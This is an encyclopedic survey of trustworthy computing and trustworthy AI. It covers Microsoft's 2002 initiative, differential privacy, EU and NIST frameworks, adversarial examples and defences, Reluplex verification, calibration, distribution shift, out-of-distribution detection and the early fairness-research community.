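The term became widely known through Bill Gates's memo to all Microsoft employees on 15 January 2002, when security flaws were damaging the company's reputation. Gates wanted Microsoft's products to be as dependable as electricity or the telephone. CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* quotes him as writing that when staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". A slide from the time, USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, records that 7,000 Microsoft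 programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

The memo drew on an internal white paper that named four pillars of trustworthy computing: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. The first three gave customers reasons to trust the products, while business integrity concerned Microsoft itself.

Outsiders were sceptical. The Register, a technology news site, suspected a public relations smokescreen. *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, welcomed the goal but warned that trust must be earned and that progress towards trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress on speed or features.

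By 2020, according to Wing, researchers used "trustworthy" for six overlapping properties of computer systems. A trustworthy system does the right thing (reliability), does no harm (safety), resists attack (security), protects people's identities and data (privacy), is running when people need it (availability) and is easy to use (usability).

In the mid-2010s, researchers began to include concerns from fairness and transparency research in what they meant by trustworthiness. The US research plan of 2016 had already grouped explainability with trust and defence against attacks. In early 2018, the University of Cambridge described a new initiative on "trustworthy technologies" that brought computer scientists together with lawyers and other scholars. Two of its researchers, Jat Singh and Adrian Weller, discussed privacy, reliability, transparency and discrimination as parts of one problem.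 Wing's paper listed the additions.

| Property added for AI | Wing's question, in brief |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well does the system do on new data? |
| Robustness | How much does the result change when the input changes? |
| Fairness | Are the outcomes unbiased? |
| Accountability | Who or what is responsible for the outcome? |
| Transparency | Can an outside observer see how the system produced the outcome? |
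| Interpretability or explainability | Can someone justify the outcome with an explanation that people understand? |
| Ethics | Did the developers collect the data ethically, and will people use the results ethically? |

Wing argues that AI needs the longer list partly because it behaves differently from ordinary software. Programmers can mostly describe an ordinary program in fixed logical steps. A machine learning model works with probabilities, nobody wrote its rules by hand, and its behavior depends on its training data. A recruiting tool might treat one population of applicants fairly and the next unfairly with the same code. These differences also make it harder to prove that a model has a given property, and some properties, such as ethics, may never have a formal definition.

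Her argument works best for accuracy and robustness. Fairness and accountability mattered for older software too. E-Verify, for example, did not learn from data, but it made more mistakes about non-citizens than about citizens. Fairness and accountability probably joined the list because governments and companies were using software for more important decisions, and because lawyers and social scientists had begun to study it.

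### Differential privacy

Privacy was already one of Microsoft's pillars, and in 2006 it acquired a precise definition. Cynthia Dwork, later a co-author of "Fairness Through Awareness", and three colleagues proposed differential privacy, which limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's data. Let M be an analysis that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

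P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

If ε is close to zero, the two probabilities have to be almost equal, so the result reveals almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data or what their record contains.

A survey about illegal drugs could achieve this with coins. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs then says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who has not says "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" is weak evidence about any one person, but the researchers can still learn about the group. The expected share of "yes" answers is 25% plus half the true share of drug users, so if 30% say "yes", the estimated share of drug users is 10%.

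The condition is similar in form to the rule for individual fairness that Dwork and her colleagues proposed later, which requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. But in practice, privacy and fairness can conflict. The coins typically throw the survey's estimate off by about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people, and by about 12 points with 50. A method that protects everyone's privacy equally can therefore make it much harder to find out how a system treats a small minority.

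### Lists of properties in policy and research

The European expert group's 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- People keep control of their own decisions and can oversee the system.
- The system is safe and technically robust.
- It protects privacy, and its developers manage data properly.
- It is transparent.
- It treats a diverse public fairly and does not discriminate.
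- It is good for society and the environment.
- Someone is accountable for it.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the group, objected that "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense and served as ethics washing, a way of looking ethical without changing much. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports his objection but also finds that the guidelines strongly influenced how people later measured trustworthiness.

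In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. It describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. These characteristics do not include environmental well-being or human oversight, which are on the European list.

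Simion and Kelp complain that lists of the properties of trustworthy AI do not explain why a property belongs on them. Wing's list ends with "others, yet to be identified". A developer also cannot use a list to decide what to do when two properties conflict. Wing accepts that a developer might have to give up some accuracy for fairness, so two companies could make opposite choices and both call their systems trustworthy.

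Researchers also use the words on these lists in different ways. In a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, nearly all from NIST's framework. About 14% of the papers contained at least one. For each term, they then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021.

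Papers usually used most of the terms in NIST's sense, but some terms often had other meanings. About half the papers that mentioned safety were about using AI to make something else safer, such as a construction site. A third of the papers on reliability had a similar aim, such as making a tunnel-boring machine more reliable. Nearly two-thirds of the papers that mentioned bias used the word in a technical sense, such as for a number that a neural network adjusts during training. A government that counted papers containing "safety" or "bias" would therefore overestimate the amount of research on safe or unbiased AI.

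Of the papers that contained any of the terms, 88% contained only one. The count excludes anything discussed only in the body of a paper, but it suggests that most researchers worked on one property at a time, even though policymakers wanted all of them together.

### Trustworthiness in the EU AI Act

The European Union wrote the term into law with the AI Act. In a 2020 policy paper, the European Commission had named lack of trust as a main reason people and businesses were slow to adopt AI. Its 2021 proposal for the Act aimed to promote adoption and deal with the risks. The Act bans uses that lawmakers considered unacceptably risky and requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit, to pass an assessment before they go on sale.

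*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A regulator may decide that the risk from a system is worth taking, while the people the system affects still have good reasons to distrust the company or public body that uses it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also objected that developers would largely assess their own systems, and wanted the public to help judge the risks.

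*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more sympathetic. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so the Act lets them rely on the CE mark instead. High-risk systems must carry this mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods, and regulators oversee the certification. This is the kind of evidence O'Neill wanted, because non-experts can use it. But the mark is only as reliable as the assessment behind it, so the objection about self-assessment is serious.

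*Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. The omission seems sensible, since people may not trust AI systems even if a law requires companies to build better ones.

The requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, had postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

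## Robustness, formal verification and uncertainty estimates

By the time Wing put robustness on her list, researchers had known for years that a change to an input too small to see could completely alter a neural network's answer. They tried to train networks that resist such changes, prove limits on what a network will do, and flag answers that were likely to be wrong.

### Adversarial examples

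Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label to an image. With x for the image, r for the change and l for the wrong label, the problem is to

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

while keeping every pixel within the normal range of brightness. The exact answer is hard to compute, but an approximate method worked on every image they tried. In one set of photographs, changes that are very hard to see made the network label every picture "ostrich". They called such altered inputs adversarial examples.

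Random changes reduced accuracy far less than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples. When digits were altered to fool one small network, another misclassified 20.3% of them, but it made no errors on digits with larger random changes. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target network, because he can build a similar one and alter images to fool that instead.

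Some researchers blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by

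ε × m × n,

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.1 and that ε is 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

| Number of pixels | Rise in the score from the attack | Typical shift from random changes of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
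| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If the classifier answers "dog" whenever the score is above zero, the attack changes its answer to "dog" by raising a 10,000-pixel photograph's score from −5 to +5. Random changes mostly cancel out, which fits what Szegedy and his colleagues found with noise.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and his colleagues therefore treated the network as if it were linear near the image and computed

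x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the error that training is meant to reduce, θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the error. This "fast gradient sign method" takes only one gradient calculation per image. With ε at 0.25, it caused a good digit classifier to mislabel 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

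The success of an attack that needs so little computation is evidence for the linear explanation, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. A network built from simple units divides its possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one, and the original image and its altered version lay in different regions. The combined effect of many tiny changes is probably still part of the explanation for deep networks, but it can't be all of it.

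### Adversarial training and the defences that failed

An obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and his colleagues did this, the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on large one-step changes could learn to handle those particular changes and still have no resistance to an attack that took several smaller steps. They stated the goal as a min-max problem:

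min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as any change of up to ε per pixel. L is the network's error on one image, and E is the average over all images. The inner part finds the worst allowed change δ to each image, and the outer part finds the weights θ that keep the error low despite those changes.

In practice, the training program

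1. starts from a random point within the allowed range around an image;
2. moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error;
3. moves any pixel that has gone beyond ε back to the limit;
4. repeats the last two steps several times;
5. adjusts the network's weights to classify the altered image correctly.

Mądry and his colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (a dataset called MNIST) and on small colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10).

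| | Digits, changes up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Photographs, changes up to 8 steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images, ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy on clean images, adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under the strongest direct attack, adversarial training | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The ordinary digit network classified only 6.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack. The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 8 percentage points. It also required larger networks, because small ones trained this way gave every image the same label.

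The min-max formula would provide a guarantee if training solved the inner problem exactly, but training only approximates the solution. To check how much the approximation might miss, Mądry and his colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended in different places but reached similar loss values, so the researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment is good evidence for this conjecture but doesn't prove it. The protection also applies mainly to changes in S, the set allowed during training, and a network trained against small changes to every pixel may have little resistance to other kinds.

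Most of the rival defences did not last. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Their inventors had argued that each would work even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. That stops attacks that follow the gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist and other methods can find them.

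Some defences, for instance, cleaned each image before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient. Because cleaning changes an image only slightly, Athalye and his colleagues ran the step normally but calculated the gradient as if it had done nothing. Against defences that altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. They completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on useless gradients and partly defeated the other. Without added adversarial training, the six had accuracies between 0% and 9% under attack. Mądry's method, one of the two that did not rely on useless gradients, kept 47% accuracy on the photographs.

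Athalye and his colleagues also listed warning signs of a poor test. For example, an attack that is allowed to change images without limit but still sometimes fails is faulty, because it could have turned every image grey. Other researchers began to use the list as a test for defences to pass, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can rely on useless gradients without showing the listed signs. A published accuracy under attack is best read as an upper limit, because a single untried attack could lower it.

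RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces this problem by testing every model with the same strong set of attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images attacked under the same limit of 8 steps that Mądry used. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the leaderboard's best figures are 75.22% and 42.66%. Progress seems to have slowed. The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024, as do the newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard.

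Much of the gain since 2017 probably came from larger networks and more training data. The record holder is a very large network trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. A mid-sized network using a defence tested in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still classified only 48 to 50% of attacked photographs correctly.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by the researchers who set the record, casts doubt on whether scale will be enough. It estimates that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. People match the original label on only about 90% of these images, because the attack changes the rest so much that the label no longer fits. Some of the answers that the benchmark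 counts as network errors are therefore reasonable.

### Proving a property for every input

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Formal verification tries to rule this out by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in some region. For example, the region could be all images within a distance δ of a given photograph, and the property could be that they all get the same label. The region contains far too many images to test one by one, so a verifier instead searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property, and either finds one or proves that none exists. Chip designers routinely use such methods.

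Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a verifier for networks made of ReLUs, the most common type of unit at the time. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The weighted sums are easy to handle with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. But each ReLU can be on or off, so a verifier that tries every combination for n units faces 2ⁿ linear problems, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and his colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

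Reluplex (ReLU with simplex) avoids most of this work by postponing the choice between the two cases. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLUs, which receive x and −x, and the network adds their outputs. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce a total of at least 0.5?

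1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, which makes the network's output too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The sum now requires one of the ReLUs to supply 0.5, so Reluplex sets the first one's output to 0.5.
3. That ReLU's input is still 0, which contradicts its output, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. This makes x = 0.5 and gives the second ReLU an input of −0.5, for which its output of 0 is already correct.

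The values now satisfy all the constraints, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any ReLU into its two cases, on and off. It splits a ReLU only after correcting it five times. It also tracks the range of values each variable can take, which often shows which case a ReLU must be in. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

Katz and his colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds as input, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a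 weak or strong turn to the left or right. Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could rule out a dangerous input between the ones they tried.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; time ran out for 4 | 110 hours |
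| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11 hours |

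The counterexample confirmed a fault also seen in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was in the property they had written.

Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, and although Katz and his colleagues checked that the rounding errors stayed small, they acknowledged that this falls short of a strict guarantee. Its proofs also cover only the advice given to aircraft and do not show that aircraft following it will avoid collisions.

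Network size was the main obstacle. Earlier tools could handle only about 20 hidden units, so 300 was a big advance, but Mądry's small digit classifier had 1,024 units in one layer. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases a standard solver has to explore grows exponentially with the number of on-or-off choices. Larger input regions are also harder to verify. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, proving that changes of up to 0.01 made no difference to the advice took 6 seconds, while proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 4 hours.

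Later verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, use graphics processors to calculate limits on each layer's outputs. They can handle image networks with millions of weights, usually for small changes to a given image. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the older Reluplex method to convolutional networks, the usual design for images in the 2010s. Large language models are often more than a thousand times bigger than the networks these tools can verify.

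### The Verified AI agenda

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) pointed out that a verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise statement of the property to prove. Engineers can usually supply all three for a computer chip, but each is a research problem for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. The paper set out five challenges and proposed a response to each.

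| Challenge | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Nobody can list everything a car may meet | Identify what the system assumes about its surroundings, and monitor those assumptions while it runs |
| Nobody has a formula for what counts as a pedestrian | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object |
| The learned parts are complicated and may keep changing | Develop simpler mathematical descriptions of them that include their uncertainty |
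| Existing tools are too slow and mostly give yes-or-no answers | Use randomised methods, and measure how well a property holds |
| Verification comes after the design is finished | Use the specification to guide training, and combine checks before and during use |

The second response is sensible, since "stay two metres away from everything" is much easier to write down than a definition of a pedestrian. But the car measures the distance with its own sensors. If its vision network fails to detect someone, the car may calculate that it is keeping its distance when it is not, so the rule still relies on the assumption that the sensors detect pedestrians. Specifications have become harder to write as systems have become more general. An aircraft adviser has five possible outputs, whereas nobody has a formal definition of a helpful or truthful answer from a language model.

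### Calibration and temperature scaling

When no proof is available, a reliable estimate of confidence is a partial substitute. A hospital could let a program handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor. This works only if the program is usually right in those high-confidence cases.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied the idea of calibration to a network's confidence in its own answers: of those it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. To measure how far a network departs from this, they sorted its answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

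ECE = Σ over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose a network gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 80% in the first group, 10 points below the confidence, and 60% in the second, equal to the confidence. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points.

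Newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had a calibration error of 4.85%, while a modern 110-layer network was overconfident and had an error of 16.53%. Guo and his colleagues suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one run, this late stage of training reduced the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

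They recommended a very simple correction called temperature scaling. A network's last layer produces a number zₖ for each label, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every number by the same constant T first:

probability of label k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If the numbers for three labels are 4, 2 and 0, the ordinary softmax (T = 1) gives the top label a probability of 87%. With T = 2, the probability falls to 67%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change. Developers choose the T that fits best on examples not used in training, which takes a fraction of a second.

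| Task and network | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Newsgroup posts | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters news stories | 0.85% | 0.91% |

On the image tasks, this one constant generally did better than more flexible corrections. A version that adjusted thousands of numbers fitted its small set of examples too closely and raised the CIFAR-100 error to 25.49%.

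A network can have low calibration error, however, without its confidence scores showing which answers are more likely to be wrong. For example, a network that is right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 70% confidence in every answer, but a doctor using it could not tell from those scores which answers to check.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that some of the newest and most accurate image models were also among the best calibrated, so greater accuracy does not necessarily mean worse calibration. Temperature scaling is still in use, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) studies its mathematical properties. Developers of language models use the same temperature constant to control how random the generated text is.

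### Distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs

Guo and his colleagues assumed that the examples used to choose T came from the same source as the cases the network would later be used on. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes that accuracy and calibration both tend to get worse when this assumption is false. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. There was such a shift when Ribeiro and his colleagues tried the newsgroup classifier on ordinary web pages.

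In the notation of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), developers train a model on data with a distribution p₀ and use it on data with a distribution p*. The usual correction assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs x changes but the relation between an input and its outcome y stays the same:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x).

Developers can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that types of cases that will be more common in use count for more.

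Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, 10% of them from people over 80, and wants to use its model in a town where half the patients are over 80. Each older patient's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each younger patient's gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With 1,000 older patients in the data, this weighting works well. If there are only ten, each has a weight of 500, and together they make up half the total weight. A single wrong prediction about one of them raises the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points. If there are none, p₀(x) is zero for older patients and no weight can make up for the missing information. In general, the further apart the two distributions are, the larger the variance of the estimate, which can be infinite.

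The assumption behind the method is also strong, and developers cannot test it without outcomes from the new setting. For example, it would fail for the pneumonia model at a hospital that did not send asthma patients straight to intensive care. The relation between asthma and death would differ there, and no reweighting of the inputs would correct the model.

Importance weighting is harder with deep networks. Estimating the importance weights for complex data such as images requires a good summary of their features, which usually comes from a trained network, but training that network properly requires the weights. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) describes this circularity and addresses it by alternating between estimating the weights and training the network.

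Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested a very simple detector, which flags an input if the network's highest softmax probability is low. Although a digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%, its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so a threshold could often separate the two.

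They measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Average confidence on unfamiliar data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
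| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 93% | 61% |

The detector did worst on blog posts, which were the most similar to the training data. This is a serious weakness in practice, because a person might not think to check an input that looks almost familiar. The same score detected ordinary mistakes on familiar data fairly well, with an AUC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) improved on these results with a detector called ODIN. In one comparison, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the 2016 baseline also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones, while ODIN accepted only 4.3%. Gains of this size did not carry over to every problem, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat for general use.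 Researchers continue to compare new detectors with the baseline.

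## The groups, workshops and funders behind the work

Several of the people who developed these methods spoke at a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the workshop, called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), at NIPS, the large machine learning conference now known as NeurIPS. The announcement on the NeurIPS website included questions about formal definitions, readable classifiers, and whether a classifier can stay accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on, a problem faced by a lender that penalises capital letters.

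### The talks in Montreal

Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel, described the day on her blog, mathbabe. Michael Tschantz presented the AdFisher experiments on Google's job adverts. O'Neil wondered in what sense such a finding is real. Google constantly changes its system and advertisers' budgets vary, so the same experiment might give a different result an hour later.

Sorelle Friedler presented the repair that ranks people within their own group. O'Neil illustrated it with a mathematics department that wants 40% of its graduate students to be women. The department would rank men and women separately and make offers from the top of each list. O'Neil said this was essentially affirmative action and saw that as a point in its favour.

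Foster Provost described a program that explained why a model predicted, from someone's Facebook "likes", that the person was gay. It listed the likes that had contributed most to the prediction. This post-hoc explanation came more than a year before LIME.

David Robinson and Harlan Yu advised civil rights groups in Washington and had contributed to the White House review. People discussing their talk complained that witnesses in Congress relied on cherry-picked examples, and decided that they needed such examples too, preferably with innocent victims. This was probably good political advice, and it helps explain why a few cases, such as COMPAS, get so much attention in the public debate.

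### Styles of research

The main groups differed in what they counted as a result.

| Group | Some of the people | Characteristic work |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell and Harvard | Jon Kleinberg, Manish Raghavan, Sendhil Mullainathan, Cynthia Dwork (at Harvard from 2017) | Proof that calibration conflicts with balanced scores (2016) |
| University of Pisa | Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri, Franco Turini | Searching records of past decisions for discriminatory rules (2008) |
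| Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Germany | Krishna Gummadi, Muhammad Bilal Zafar | Fairness constraints during training (2015 to 2017) |
| Utah and Haverford | Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Sorelle Friedler | A test and a repair based on the four-fifths rule (2014) |
| Carnegie Mellon | Anupam Datta, Amit Datta | Automated audits of Google's adverts (2014) |
| Princeton | Edward Felten, Joshua Kroll | Cryptographic proof that an agency followed its own rule (2016) |
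| Data & Society, New York | danah boyd | Social research on data and automation (from 2014) |
| AI Now Institute, New York University | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | Reports on the social effects of AI (institute launched in 2017) |
| Microsoft Research, New York | Hanna Wallach, Kate Crawford | Combining machine learning with social science |
| Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute | Jat Singh, Adrian Weller | Linking transparency, reliability and trust |

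The theorists at Cornell and Harvard needed almost no data for their proof. It applies to every risk score, but it cannot show whether a particular county uses its score unjustly.

The data-mining groups started from records. The Pisa researchers extracted if-then rules from past decisions and checked how much each rule changed when they added a protected attribute. Suppose a bank refused 20% of applicants from a certain city who wanted small loans, but 60% of the foreign workers among them. Adding "foreign worker" to the rule triples the refusal rate, and an auditor can flag every rule whose ratio exceeds a limit taken from the law. At the Max Planck Institute, Gummadi's team constrained the classifier during training by limiting the correlation between a person's group and their distance from the line between acceptance and refusal. Standard training methods can handle this constraint.

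Researchers could compare such methods only on shared data, and few suitable datasets existed. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined 224 papers from the field's main conference. Of the 75 that used a ready-made dataset, about 19% used data on adults' incomes, 17% used COMPAS and 11% used a set of German credit records published in 1994. A correction that works on those three datasets may not work on a modern lender's data.

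Auditors at Carnegie Mellon studied products in use, so their findings were about real companies, but the products could change before anyone repeated the test. The Princeton group avoided this problem by designing records that an agency would create as it made each decision. Their method works only if the agency adopts it, either by choice or because a law requires it.

The legal and social researchers asked who had power over a system and whether anyone should use it at all. AI Now opened on 15 November 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. At the time, Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker had founded a research group at Google. The COMPAS theorems, the advert audits and the word-vector tests had all appeared by the time Gershgorn (2017) wrote, in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, that there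 was almost no research on how AI affects society, so the claim was an exaggeration. It was closer to the truth for studies of hospitals, courts and workplaces that used these systems. AI Now's first product as an institute, the *AI Now 2017 Report* by Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), grew out of a symposium and workshop.

Microsoft's New York laboratory tried to combine these styles. According to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Wallach argued in her talk at the 2014 workshop that computer scientists should pay more attention to the small datasets nested inside large ones, where the average pattern may not hold. An example is the minority group whose exam scores a single classifier misreads. Wallach also wanted social scientists to work alongside machine learning specialists. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted that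 it would spread, because finance, unlike the technology companies, had no tradition of employing social scientists. The laboratory's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE) draws on anthropology, law and political science, among other subjects, according to Microsoft Research's *FATE*.

At Cambridge, Singh worked on ways for people to check what happens to data they hand over, and two lawyers were about to join his computer science department in 2018. Weller had worked in trading at banks and hedge funds for years before turning to research. He gave the University of Cambridge the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated traders reacted to one unusually large sale and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off US shares in 36 minutes. This may be why he treated reliability and transparency together, since a trading firm could fully understand its own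 program and still not foresee how it would interact with many others like it. At the Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, he worked on explanations, reliable performance in real settings and removing bias.

People moved between these groups or belonged to several at once. Barocas has been at Microsoft Research, Cornell and Data & Society, according to Data & Society's *Solon Barocas*. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, who had helped devise the four-fifths repair, later wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* with boyd and Andrew Selbst. It criticises technical fixes that ignore the institution around them. The people who built corrections and the people who distrusted them were therefore less strictly divided than the papers suggest.

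### From a workshop to a conference

FAT/ML met again alongside other machine learning and data-mining conferences in 2015, 2017 and 2018, according to *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026). In 2016, the machine learning conference ICML hosted more specialised workshops, including one on human interpretability, where Lipton presented his critique of the word "interpretable", and one on reliable machine learning "in the wild", which dealt with unfamiliar data and attackers. Other researchers started workshops on recommender systems, language processing and algorithmic transparency.

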